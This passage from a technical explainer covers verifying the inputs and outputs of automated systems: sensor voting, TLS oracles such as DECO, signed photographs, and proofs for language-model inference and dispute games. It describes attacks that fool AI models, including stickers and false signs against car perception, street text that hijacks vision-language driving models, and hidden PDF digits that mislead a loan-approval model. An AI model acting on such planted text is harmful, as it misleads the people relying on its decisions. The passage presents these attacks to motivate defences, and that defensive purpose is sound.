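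Wang and colleagues think a form of memory explains much of the difference. Once these cars detect a sign, they store its type and position until they have passed it, whereas ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds. An attack that hides a stop sign from these cars must therefore work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that makes the car register a false sign needs to work only once.

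If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, stickers that hide the sign 90% of the time have only a 35% probability of hiding it all ten times (0.9¹⁰). A false sign that fools the detector just 10% of the time has a 65% probability of fooling it at least once. In practice, successive pictures resemble each other, so the results aren't independent and remembering earlier detections has a smaller effect than this.

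When the study accounted for memory, some sign-hiding attacks that had seemed to work 50% to 90% of the time worked at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker knew every detail of the model. But the same memory makes false signs more effective, and a car that registers a stop sign where there is none may brake unexpectedly. Carmakers therefore need to consider both effects when they evaluate this design.

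### False echoes and misleading words

Lidar doesn't depend on paint or lettering, but a false echo can make it report the wrong distance. It sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 m out and back, which puts the object 30 m away. If a pulse from another source reaches the detector after 100 nanoseconds and the lidar accepts it as the echo, it reports an object at 15 m, even though the timer and the calculation have both worked correctly. Researchers have studied false signals like this, and signals that jam a sensor, for lidar, radar and cameras.

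Words in the scene can cause a different problem for driving systems built on vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. An ordinary sign detector only sorts signs into types, but a vision-language model can also read a sentence on a placard and may turn or drive on because of it, much as text on a web page can hijack a software agent. A sharper picture doesn't prevent this, because the model has read the words correctly. The specification needs a rule about which words in the street can affect the system's driving.

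### Voting and shared causes

With three sensors, a program can both detect a disagreement and resolve it by following the majority. Suppose each of three stop-sign detectors is wrong 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, or 0.0297%. The probability that all three are wrong is 0.01³, or 0.0001%. The majority is therefore wrong about 0.03% of the time, less than one-thirtieth as often as a single detector.

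Suppose that in another 0.1% of cases a shared cause, such as a board over the sign, makes all three detectors wrong. The majority is then wrong about 0.13% of the time, and the shared cause accounts for most of the errors. Adding two more detectors of the same quality would cut the rate of independent errors to about 0.001%, but the total error rate would still be about 0.10%. Removing the shared cause is then better than buying more sensors.

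A majority isn't the only possible rule. If each detector misses 1% of real signs and also reports a sign 1% of the time when there is none, the choice of rule has these effects, leaving shared causes aside:

| The car stops if | It misses a real sign | It stops for no sign |
|---|---:|---:|
| any detector reports a sign | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| at least two report a sign | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| all three report a sign | 2.97% | 0.0001% |

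The right rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would cause. Stopping whenever any detector reports a sign might suit a delivery robot on a pavement, but on a fast road the false stops could cause rear-end collisions. A car has no equivalent of switching MCAS off, because both braking and driving on can be dangerous.

Three identical cameras running the same model are a poor defence against stickers designed to fool it, because a pattern that fools one will probably fool the others. Sensors of different kinds share fewer weaknesses. For example, low sun can dazzle a camera without affecting radar. But an extra sensor helps only if it can detect the feature in question. If a prankster covers a stop sign with a speed-limit board, lidar may confirm that there is a flat object on a post, but it is poorly suited to reading the board. The car effectively depends on the camera alone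 to read the sign, so a vote among its sensors would give false confidence in the result.

### Checks over time and against a map

A program can also check whether a reading is physically plausible. On the Ethiopian flight, a simple limit on the angle of attack would have rejected 74.5 degrees, and so would a limit on how fast the reading could change. That second limit would not have caught the Lion Air fault, because that sensor was wrong by a steady 21 degrees from the start. Comparing each plane's two sensors would have caught both faults.

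As a car approaches a real sign, the sign should stay in one place and grow larger in the picture at a predictable rate. This test catches a false sign that flashes up in a single picture, but not one on a solid board fixed to a post. The program must also avoid rejecting real objects. If it ignored every object that appeared suddenly at close range, it would reject some false lidar echoes, but it might also ignore a child who steps out from behind a parked van.

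A map of known stop signs is more useful against the board, because a prankster in the street can't change it. The car could stop when either the camera detects a sign or the map shows one. If the camera misses 1% of signs, the map lacks 2%, and these errors are independent, both miss only 0.02% of signs. However, the car would also stop for signs that the council has removed since the last map update. Letting the map overrule the camera when only the camera detects a sign would be a mistake, because no map shows a crossing guard's hand-held sign or the stop arm on a school bus.

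### A signed picture of a false scene

If a car's camera digitally signed each picture, the car's computer could detect a picture that someone had substituted by tapping into the wiring, but a signature may not be enough to establish whether to trust the camera's pictures.

If a board covers a stop sign, a camera facing it produces a validly signed picture of the board. The camera would also sign a picture of an empty road if someone held a screen showing one in front of it. A stronger signature or a better-protected key would not help, because the scene was misleading before the camera signed anything. The "valid" label on the 737 MAX's angle readings had the same limitation, since an intact circuit can carry a false angle.

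Signatures are still useful for the map, because the car needs to know that it really came from the mapmaker.

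## Inputs from other computers and documents

Most organisations don't digitally sign the documents that people use as evidence, such as bank statements, payslips and medical records. The person who hands over the document often wants a particular decision and has had a chance to alter the file.

### A bank statement with hidden figures

Allen and colleagues describe a lender whose AI model approves or rejects loan applications. An applicant, Bob, downloads statements from his bank's website and uploads them to the lender. A PDF can contain text that doesn't show on the page, such as white text on a white background. Bob adds hidden text that changes the figures the model reads, but a loan officer who opens the file sees nothing wrong.

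Suppose the page shows an opening balance of $2,143.19, deposits of $19,843.10, withdrawals of $4,118.27 and a closing balance of $17,868.02. With the hidden digits, the model reads an opening balance of $102,143.19 and a closing balance of $117,868.02. Both versions add up, so checking the arithmetic would not expose the change.

The lender can defeat this trick by giving the model a picture of the page, because text-recognition software doesn't pick up the hidden digits either. But Bob could also visibly type in a higher balance, and then the officer and the model would both read the same false figure. The lender therefore needs evidence that the statement came unaltered from Bob's bank. Bob also has reason to worry, because his statements reveal much more than the lender needs to know and could leak from its systems.

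### Why the secure connection doesn't help

Bob's browser already fetches the statement over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". When the connection opens, the bank's server proves its identity with a digital signature, and the server and the browser agree on secret keys. The server then encrypts each piece of data and, instead of signing it, adds a tag called a message authentication code (MAC), which it computes from the data and a shared key. The browser recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the two don't match.

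The tag is good evidence for Bob, because only he and the server have the key and he knows he didn't write the page. But it gives the lender no evidence, since Bob could have changed the balance, computed a new tag with the shared key, and given the lender a complete recording of the session that passes every check.

Banks could solve this by signing their pages, and some websites already sign certain data, such as login credentials. But every bank would have to upgrade its servers. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) also points out that a website that controls the signing can decide which data its users may take elsewhere. Three kinds of oracle work with websites as they are, and each stops Bob from forging a page in a different way.

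### Fetching the page inside a TEE

Town Crier, a system from 2016, moves the browser's end of the connection into a TEE:

1. Bob encrypts his bank password for the program in the TEE. He also names the website and a question, such as whether his balance is above $10,000.
2. The program logs in over TLS and fetches the page. The session key stays inside the TEE, so Bob can't use it.
3. The program works out the answer and outputs it with an attestation.

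The lender has to trust the program, the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. Bob has to trust them too, because they could expose his password. An attacker with a stolen attestation key, like those extracted in the TEE.fail attack, could sign any balance. Running the program in several TEEs would protect the lender if one failed, but Bob would have to trust every machine with his password.

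In return, the program can do almost anything with the page, including feeding it to a large AI model. Allen and colleagues consider TEEs currently the only practical choice for heavy computation on private data.

### Splitting the key

DECO needs no special hardware. Bob and a verifier, which can be the lender or an oracle service acting for it, jointly act as the browser when setting up the connection. Neither has the whole key until Bob has committed to a particular page.

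Bob and the verifier can share a secret with the server, as in this example with small numbers. Everyone starts from the public number 5. The server picks the secret number 4 and sends 4 × 5 = 20. The verifier picks 3 and sends Bob 3 × 5 = 15. Bob picks 2, adds 2 × 5 = 10 to the verifier's 15, and sends the server 25. The server multiplies 25 by its secret 4 and gets 100. Bob multiplies the server's 20 by 2 and gets 40, while the verifier multiplies it by 3 and gets 60. These shares add up to 100, but neither Bob nor the verifier knows that total. Anyone could recover these secret numbers by division, so the real protocol uses points on an elliptic curve, where nobody knows a practical way to recover the secrets.

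The rest of the protocol, in its simplest variant, works as follows:

1. Bob and the verifier turn their shares into session keys by two-party computation, a technique that lets two parties calculate a result without revealing their inputs to each other. Bob receives the encryption key but only a share of the MAC key.
2. Bob requests his statement. The verifier helps to compute the tag on the request without learning what the request contains.
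3. The bank's response arrives, and Bob sends it to the verifier in encrypted form.
4. The verifier reveals its share of the MAC key, and Bob checks the tag.
5. Bob gives the verifier a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The claim might be that the balance in the response is above $10,000.

If Bob alters the balance before step 3, he can't compute a matching tag. After step 3, the verifier holds the encrypted response, so Bob can no longer change it.

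The lender must trust the verifier not to help Bob, who could forge a page if the verifier gave him the missing share early. A lender that acts as its own verifier avoids this risk. Bob doesn't have to trust the verifier with his statement, since even a dishonest verifier learns only which website he used and whether the claim is true.

Bob can also reveal part of a page instead of proving a claim about it, but this makes fraud possible. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which he sends his bank's customer service a message containing the text "balance": $5000, and then opens his list of pending messages. The bank's server sends that text back to him, so he can prove that it came from the bank. To prevent this, DECO also requires him to prove that the text appeared in the part of the response where the bank puts balances.

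In the original tests over a long-distance network, setting up the connection took 2.85 seconds, the request took 2.52 seconds and the proofs took another 3 to 13 seconds. In August 2025, TLSNotary, an implementation of key splitting from the Ethereum Foundation, took about 5 seconds for a 10-kilobyte response with an installed program and about 10 seconds in a browser, on a fast connection with little delay (TLSNotary, 2025). A new version in January 2026 was 8–16% faster on cable, fibre and 5G connections (TLSNotary, 2026).

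Much of the remaining time goes into proving things about the response without revealing it. If Bob is willing to show the whole response, he can hand over the key that decrypts it. TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026) explains that the size of the response then no longer matters. *VET Your Agent* (2025), an academic project that used the method to record an AI model's trading decisions, found other bottlenecks: the delay in setting up a connection and the limited amount of data each connection can carry.

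A delay of a few seconds hardly matters for a loan application, but TLSNotary is still unfinished. The project page from PSE, the team that develops it, lists a first production release for the second half of 2026 and says work on TLS 1.3, the newest version of the TLS protocol, is paused.

### Passing the traffic through a proxy

In the third design, Bob holds the whole session key. The verifier runs a proxy, a computer that passes data between Bob and the bank. The proxy can't read the encrypted data, but it keeps a copy of everything the bank's server sends. Bob then proves a claim about that copy. He could still encrypt a false page with his key, but the result would not match the copy.

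Using a proxy avoids the two-party computation. TLSNotary (2026) reports that the proxy is about ten times as fast as key splitting on real connections. But the verifier must be sure that the copied data came from the bank. An attacker who can reroute internet traffic between the proxy and the bank could work with Bob to insert a forged response. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend key splitting when a lot is at stake.

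A second risk is that Bob might find another key that decrypts the same data into a different message. *Proxying Is Enough* (Luo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that the proxy can't guarantee data integrity for protocols without variable padding, which is filler whose length can change. Ordinary web pages are safe from this problem because HTTP has such padding built in, according to the abstract of an earlier version published by IACR (2024), the cryptographers' association.

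Juels and Fan Zhang, who co-wrote the survey with Allen, helped design both Town Crier and DECO, including DECO's proxy version. Juels's employer, Chainlink, has turned both systems into products. The survey openly discusses each design's weaknesses, and PSE likewise describes the proxy as having lower latency but "more trust assumptions". But Allen and colleagues have a stake in the conclusion that oracles are the right remedy.

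### Committees

Oracles don't need Bob's login to fetch public data, so several can fetch the same fact independently. Developers first built such committees of oracles for smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and can't fetch outside data themselves. For example, an insurance contract might pay out automatically when a flight is late. A single dishonest oracle could trigger a false payment, so the contract combines reports from several.

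Suppose seven oracles report the length of a delay in minutes, and the contract uses the median, the middle value. Five honest oracles report 41, 42, 42, 43 and 44, and two dishonest ones report 900. The median is 43, and it would stay within the range of the honest reports however extreme the two false ones were.

Allen and colleagues write that the share of dishonest members must typically stay below one-third. The limit is lower than one-half because some members may not answer. If three of ten members may be dishonest, the committee can't wait for more than seven replies, since those three might stay silent. But the three who don't reply could instead be honest members with slow connections. Four of the seven replies would then be honest, which is still a majority. With four dishonest members, the committee could wait for only six replies, and four of those might be false.

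As with a car's sensors, the vote can fail if a single cause affects several members, for instance if they all run the same software or use the same cloud company. If all ten read the same airline's website, they will all repeat any mistake on it, so some committees use different sources.

A committee can also help with private data. Several verifiers could each take part in a DECO session with Bob, and a lender could require most of them to agree. Unlike extra TEEs, extra verifiers don't put his password at risk.

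### Protected pipelines

An oracle can show the lender that Bob's statement is genuine, but not which model read it. In 2024, Juels and Koushanfar (2024), in *Props for Machine-Learning Security*, proposed joining an oracle to a computation that can prove which program ran. They call the combination a protected pipeline, or prop. For Bob's loan, it could work like this:

1. Bob's app checks an attestation that the lender's program is running in a TEE and will keep his data private.
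2. An oracle fetches his statements from a bank on the lender's approved list and sends them to the TEE in encrypted form.
3. The model reads the statements and produces a decision.
4. The TEE signs a certificate that identifies the sources, the model and the decision.

The lender learns the decision without receiving the statements. Bob can also filter his data first, and the certificate records which filter he used. The lender has to decide which filters to accept. It could safely let Bob remove his address, but not his overdraft fees.

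In the original version, Bob runs the model on his own phone, which in effect gives him a copy of it. Running the model in a cloud TEE instead can keep it private, and for a small model, a succinct proof could replace the TEE's attestation. *πCreds* (2026) applies the idea to credentials that a model infers from private data. It runs both the oracle and the model in TEEs, so a single attestation covers the fetch and the result, but a forged attestation could then falsify both.

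Juels and Koushanfar also argue that a protected pipeline limits adversarial examples by restricting where inputs can come from. Bob can't hide digits in his statement if the file goes straight from his bank to the model. Most other defences change the model or clean up its inputs, and attackers have repeatedly found ways around them. Restricting the source of inputs could also keep forged medical records out of a training set, since an attacker would first have to get each one into a hospital's system.

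Bob can still influence a genuine statement to some extent. He can choose which accounts to show, move money between them, and write the references on his payments. If the model reads those references, he could send himself a dollar with a message intended to sway it. This gives him far less freedom than editing a file, but nobody has established how much less. Juels and Koushanfar support their claim with reasoning and an example, not an experiment.

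Allen and colleagues treat the claim as an intuition that still needs evidence, and list how to measure it as an open research question. They expect each application to need its own measure, because a bank's payment system allows different manipulations from a hospital's records. They note that researchers studying adversarial examples have mostly ignored such restrictions. A researcher could test the claim by asking two groups of people to win approval for applicants who don't qualify. One group could edit the files freely, while the other would have real bank accounts and a fixed budget. The difference in their success rates would indicate how much protection the pipeline gives, at least for that bank and that model.

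### Signed photographs

Insurers, newspapers and courts often rely on photographs from people they don't know. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard for attaching signed records to a file. A camera that follows the standard signs a record tied to the picture by a hash, using a key backed by a certificate. Editing software can add further signed records, such as a note that somebody cropped the picture. Anyone can check whether the file has changed since the last record.

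In September 2025, Nikon suspended the signing service for its Z6III camera after a user found a way to obtain a valid signature for a picture the camera hadn't taken. The user did this with the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. The camera's software signed an image it should have refused, although nobody had broken the cryptography or stolen the key. Nikon then revoked the certificates it had issued, so genuine photographs signed with them also lost its backing.

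Even with that flaw fixed, somebody could photograph an AI-generated picture on a sharp monitor, and the same trick would fool a car's signing camera. A camera that also measured depth might detect the flat screen, but not a staged accident with real cars. Text has a similar loophole, since a person can retype an AI model's words in an editor that signs what people type.

A missing record doesn't prove that a picture is fake. Most devices and websites don't support the standard, and anyone can strip the record from a file. Some projects store a hash of the record on a blockchain, so that evidence of it survives. But that evidence is useless if someone changes the picture so much that it can't be matched to the stored record.

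### Authentic but untrue

Zhang and colleagues assume in their security guarantee that the web server is honest, so whatever it returns counts as the truth. If Bob's friend sets up a website showing that Bob has $5 million, an oracle of any of the three kinds can prove that the figure came from that site. The lender's list of approved sources is therefore part of the trusted base.

The lender needs other reasons to put a source on that list. For a large bank, these can include oversight by regulators and auditors, and the bank's own interest in not overstating a balance, since the customer could withdraw the excess. A payslip from a small firm's website is weaker evidence, especially if Bob's brother owns the firm.

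Even an accurate document can mislead. Suppose a friend lends Bob $100,000 on 30 August and he pays it back on 2 September. His August statement is genuine and correct, but it makes him look able to repay more than he can. The tax figures behind Robodebt's false debts were also accurate but misleading. The lender can't rely on an oracle to choose which documents to request. In Bob's case, the September statement would show the repayment to his friend.

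## Checking that the output was computed as claimed

Even if a lender knows that Bob's bank statement is genuine and which model is supposed to read it, the decision it receives may not have come from that model. The lender could run the model again and compare the results, but customers often pay somebody else to run a program because they have no computer large enough to run it themselves. Some results, however, take much less computation to check than to produce.

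### Freivalds' test

Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a customer asks a server to multiply A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row. Each entry of the product combines a row of A with a column of B. The last entry, for example, is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, and the whole product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The server returns C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]], in which the last entry is wrong.

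In 1977 the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check the claim that C = AB without redoing the multiplication. The customer picks a random vector r of 0s and 1s, multiplies both sides by it, and compares A(Br) with Cr. A correct C always passes. The false C gives these results:

- With r = (1, 0), Br is (5, 7) and A(Br) is (19, 43). Cr is also (19, 43), so the test misses the error. This vector picks out the first column of C, which is correct.
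- With r = (0, 1), Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50). Cr is (22, 51), so the test finds the error.

The vector (1, 1) also finds the error and (0, 0) misses it, so a random choice has an even chance.

If C is not the product AB, a random vector r of 0s and 1s reveals the error with probability at least 1/2, whatever the size of the matrices. Suppose an entry in column j of C is wrong. Switching the j-th number of r between 0 and 1 changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr in the row of that entry, so the difference can't be zero for both vectors. All the vectors pair up this way, so at least half of them reveal the error. After k rounds with fresh random vectors, a false C passes with probability at most 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds.

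For matrices with n rows and n columns, the usual way of multiplying takes about n³ steps, and one round of the test takes about 3n². If n is 10,000, the multiplication takes about a trillion steps and one round takes about 300 million, so even 20 rounds take less than 1% as many steps as the multiplication.

The customer must choose r after receiving C. If the server could predict that r would be (1, 0), it could put any values in the second column and still pass the check.

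### Interactive proofs

Freivalds' test covers one operation. Interactive proofs apply the same idea to whole computations. Once a prover has fixed its claim, a verifier with much less computing power asks it random questions, then accepts or rejects the claim. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares a conventional proof to a book, because the reader can check it but can't ask questions. An interactive proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with a small probability. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) credits interactive proofs to the cryptographers Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff.

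A weak verifier can check much more if it can ask the prover questions. According to *State of the Art Report* (2023), Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in the class PSPACE has an interactive proof. These are the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomically long time.

A verifier can check a computation even faster with two provers who can't talk to each other, because it can compare their answers as a detective compares those of two suspects. According to *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), the verifier's work on a computation of T steps then grows only with a power of the logarithm of T, apart from the time needed to read the input. Even with these results, the prover's work still takes a lot of computation, which has held the technology back.

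### The sum-check protocol

Many practical systems rely on the sum-check protocol, which lets a prover convince a verifier of the total of a very long sum. Take the formula g(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + y + 4, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. Its four values are 4, 5, 6 and 10, and the prover claims that they add up to 25. The verifier could easily add four numbers, but the method also works for sums that are far too long for that:

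1. The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1, leaves x open, and sends the result, 7x + 9. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 9 and 16, and checks that they add up to 25.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. Since 7 × 5 + 9 = 44, the prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 44.
3. The prover sends g(5, y), which is 16y + 14. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 14 and 30, and checks that they add up to 44.
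4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 8, and gets 16 × 8 + 14 = 142. It then works out g(5, 8) from the original formula and also gets 142, so it accepts.

If the prover falsely claims a total of 26, the true line, 7x + 9, would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 8x + 9. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so a random x almost certainly gives different values on them. At x = 5 the false line gives 49, and the prover then has to defend the false claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 49. The prover has to keep sending false lines until the verifier computes one value of g for itself and finds that it doesn't match the prover's claim. If the verifier picks x from a billion numbers, the prover has about one chance in a billion of escaping detection in each round.

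With 30 variables the sum has more than a billion terms, but the protocol takes only 30 rounds and the verifier evaluates the formula only once. To apply the protocol to a program, engineers record every intermediate result of the computation and turn the program's rules into formulas that equal zero wherever the recorded values satisfy those rules. Each entry of a matrix product is already a sum, so the protocol suits the matrix multiplications in neural networks.

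### From conversation to succinct proof

An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who asked the questions, because anyone else might suspect that the prover saw them in advance. To make a succinct proof that anyone can check later, the prover first commits to the full record of the computation with a tree of hashes, so it can reveal single entries without sending the rest. The prover then computes each question by hashing everything it has sent so far, so changing any message also changes the questions that follow. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) calls this step the Fiat–Shamir heuristic.

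A dishonest prover can now try many false records in private until the questions happen to suit one. The proof is therefore sound only against provers with limited computing power, and the chance of success on each try has to be tiny. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a proof system for language models and calculates that the chance of cheating successfully at any round is about one in 2¹⁰³, counting some extra computation that the system requires of the prover.

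### Proofs for machine learning

Allen and colleagues describe how a company can use such a proof for an AI model:

1. The company publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. For each request, it commits to the input, runs the model and publishes the output.
3. It produces a proof that the committed weights and input give that output.
4. Anyone can check the proof against the commitments and the output, without the weights.

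If the proof is also zero-knowledge, the company can keep the weights and the customer's data private. Qiro, a lending platform, uses this approach so investors can verify that its credit scores came from the model it specified.

The proofs used to take too long to produce for large language models. In 2024 the system zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights on 2,048 tokens. By late 2026 Solberg's system could prove a run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion weights, on twice as many tokens in 92.5 seconds. Part of the gain came from a much faster graphics card. The table gives times from Solberg's paper, including his comparison with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic.

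| System and model | Weights | Tokens | Proving time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| zkLLM (2024), Llama 2 | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 s |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion (3.3 billion used per token) | 4,096 | 84.7 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 16,384 | 397.5 s |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion (16.2 billion used per token) | 24 prompts of 1,024 | 223 s |

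Solberg, who works for the company that built Sable, measured it himself, but he has published the code and commands behind the results. Figures for smaller models are harder to compare. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which aims at proofs of training, reports 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, both on 512 tokens. These times count only the operations that its proofs cover. *NanoZK* (2026) timed complete blocks, the repeating units of a language model, only at very small sizes. Its figure of about two minutes for GPT-2, a 2019 model, is a projection.

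Proving an output still takes much longer than running the model. For Qwen2.5-32B, it takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the same text with Solberg's own software, and about 90 times as long as generating it with faster standard software. At public rental prices for the graphics card, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and checking it takes 18.8 seconds on one processor core. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and a company that used them for a secret model would reveal its weights after roughly 20,000 proofs, so the system suits auditors of open models for now. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are only about 18.8 MB.

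Proof systems also differ in what they prove. Sable's proofs cover a whole reply, including the random choice of words and the rule for when to stop. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof normally covers only one token, the most likely continuation of a given text. An option in FlashProve checks every token of a reply by a looser standard, but if the company cuts the reply short, the proof still passes as a valid proof of the shorter reply.

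### The proved model and the deployed model

Companies usually run language models in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number with a limited number of digits and a movable decimal point. But proof systems work most efficiently with whole numbers. Solberg therefore replaces the model with a version that rounds every quantity to a whole number by fixed rules, and his system proves the computation of this version rather than the original.

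The rounding changes the answers. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B predicted a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions. One of the 8-bit versions that companies already use to save money differed at only 4.5%. The effect on test scores was smaller. The whole-number version scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 88.0% on school mathematics problems, compared with 83.2% and 88.6% for the original. Solberg could recover about a third of the loss in text prediction with finer rounding in one part of the model, but he estimates that this would make the proofs take 30% to 68% longer.

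A proof about the whole-number version therefore doesn't establish what the original would have answered. The company can avoid the mismatch by giving customers the whole-number version. Solberg wrote software for this, which generated text at 79% of the speed of a standard 8-bit version when handling 32 requests at a time. Anyone who relies on safety tests of the original model would then have to repeat them on the whole-number version.

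In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) instead tries to prove that the floating-point computation companies already run was done correctly. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a graphics card, far longer for its size than Sable's proofs. The argument that Song's proofs hide the model is still incomplete.

Using whole numbers also creates a risk, because the proof systems keep only remainders after division by a fixed prime. If the prime were 101, the sum 60 + 50 = 110 would leave a remainder of 9, and a proof about remainders alone would accept the claim that 60 + 50 = 9. Sable uses a prime of about two billion, but some sums inside a language model come close to that, so it must also prove that each quantity stays within a safe range. In one of Solberg's tests, a forged proof failed, but it passed once he removed one of these range checks. The rules that describe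 the program to the proof system belong to the trusted base, because an error in them can let a false output through even if the cryptography is perfect.

### Accountable Algorithms

A government can use the same pattern for decisions about people, as Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They wanted agencies to be able to show "procedural regularity", which roughly means that an agency fixed its rule before it saw the individual cases and then applied it to everyone.

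Publishing the rule and all the data would also demonstrate this, but it is often a bad idea. A tax office that explained exactly how it picks returns for an audit would teach people how to avoid one, and the returns themselves are private. With commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, an agency can keep both secret. For a public benefit, the process could work like this:

1. Before any claims arrive, the agency publishes a commitment to its program.
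2. It runs the program on each claim and commits to the data it used.
3. It sends each claimant the decision, with a proof that the committed program produces it from that claimant's data.
4. If somebody goes to court, the judge can order the agency to open the commitments and can examine the program in private.

The claimant then knows that no official wrote a special rule for them or changed the rule after reading their claim. A lottery needs one more precaution, because an agency that picks its own random numbers could try several until a friend wins. To prevent this, the agency can commit to a secret number before applications close and later combine it with a number drawn in public.

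*Accountable Algorithms* uses the US diversity visa lottery as an example. In 2011 the State Department cancelled a draw because its program had picked about 90% of the winners from people who applied on the first two days. A proof of correct execution would not have prevented this, because the fault was in the program. Kroll and colleagues therefore combine such proofs with verification of the software. Robodebt could have passed all these checks, because the fault was in its rule, which was unlawful.

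### Settling a dispute in 30 rounds

Rerunning a program takes far less computation than proving that the first run was correct. In optimistic execution, a provider posts its output with a deposit, and everyone accepts the output unless somebody objects within a fixed period. Other people can rerun the program and object if they get a different result. If someone objects, a referee (on a blockchain, a smart contract) has to decide who is right, even though it can't run the whole program.

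The dispute game narrows the disagreement to a single step. Suppose a program starts with 1 and doubles it eight times. The honest party's results are 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256. The dishonest party has 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 65, 130 and 260.

1. The referee asks both for the result after step 4. Both answer 16, so the disagreement begins in steps 5 to 8.
2. It asks for the result after step 6. The answers are 64 and 65, so the disagreement begins in step 5 or 6.
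3. It asks for the result after step 5. Both answer 32, so the disputed step is step 6.

The referee doubles 32, gets 64, and takes the deposit of the party who answered 65. Both parties commit to all their results at the start, so neither can change them during the game. In a real program each result is the state of the computer's whole memory, and the parties send only a hash of it.

Eight steps take three rounds because each round halves the range. A trace of 2³⁰ steps, about 1.07 billion, takes 30 rounds. The referee then executes one step. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues note in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) that Arbitrum and Optimism, two systems that process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, already use this method.

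Accepting an output unless someone objects works only if at least one honest party has the input, reruns the program and objects in time. A deposit that providers lose if they are caught can discourage cheating without anyone rerunning everything. If a provider saves $1 by giving a false answer and checkers rerun one answer in 20, a penalty of more than $20 makes cheating unprofitable on average. But rerunning costs money too, and checkers who never find a false answer may stop checking unless someone pays them.

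The original version doesn't suit large AI models well. According to Allen and colleagues, this version updates a tree of hashes whenever the program writes to memory, which slows a large model too much. Newer systems treat a whole operation, such as a matrix multiplication, as one step. This leaves the referee with more work at the end, though if the matrices contain only whole numbers, it could check the result with Freivalds' test instead of multiplying them again.

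### Why honest computers disagree

The dispute game assumes that two honest parties get exactly the same result. Floating-point arithmetic breaks this assumption because rounding makes the order of additions matter. Suppose a computer keeps four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000, and adding the other 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001.

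A graphics chip splits a long sum among many small processors and then combines their partial results. The order in which it combines them depends on the chip's design and the software, and *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can even change between two runs on the same chip. A different order can change the result, normally by a tiny amount. But if a language model rates two next words almost equally, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking, and everything the model writes after that word may differ as well. A referee who required identical results could therefore penalize an honest provider because its chip differs from the challenger's.

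Allen and colleagues explain that Verde, a dispute system for AI models, uses a software library called RepOps to fix the order of floating-point operations so that different chips produce identical results. The referee can then demand an exact match. However, the referee must hold the entire program and be able to carry out steps as large as a matrix multiplication, so a smart contract can't easily serve as the referee. Yao and colleagues object that fixing the order also means giving up the chip makers' fast software.

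TAO lets the results differ within limits. It has two kinds of limit for each operation in the model. A theoretical limit follows from the standard rules for floating-point rounding and covers the worst case. An empirical limit comes from running the operation on several chips beforehand and recording how far the results differ. For language models, the empirical limits are 100 to 1,000 times tighter.

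If a challenger's results differ from the provider's by more than the empirical limit, the two play a version of the dispute game that can cut the model into more than two parts at each round. With ten parts per round, a model of 1,000 operations takes three rounds. The referee then checks the last disputed operation against the theoretical limit, which takes little compute. If that doesn't settle the dispute, a small committee reruns the operation and votes according to the empirical limit. This step requires a majority of the committee to be honest.

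A dishonest provider could still try to change the final answer by adding small errors at every operation, each within its limit. When Yao and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, up to 2.4% of their attacks succeeded under the theoretical limits alone. None succeeded under the empirical limits, and the system accused no honest provider. In normal use, TAO slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%. These tests used 32-bit numbers, but companies often run large models with less precise numbers, which makes rounding errors larger. The 0.3% figure also excludes the work done by challengers, who need hardware about as powerful as the provider's.

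### Checking a path through the model

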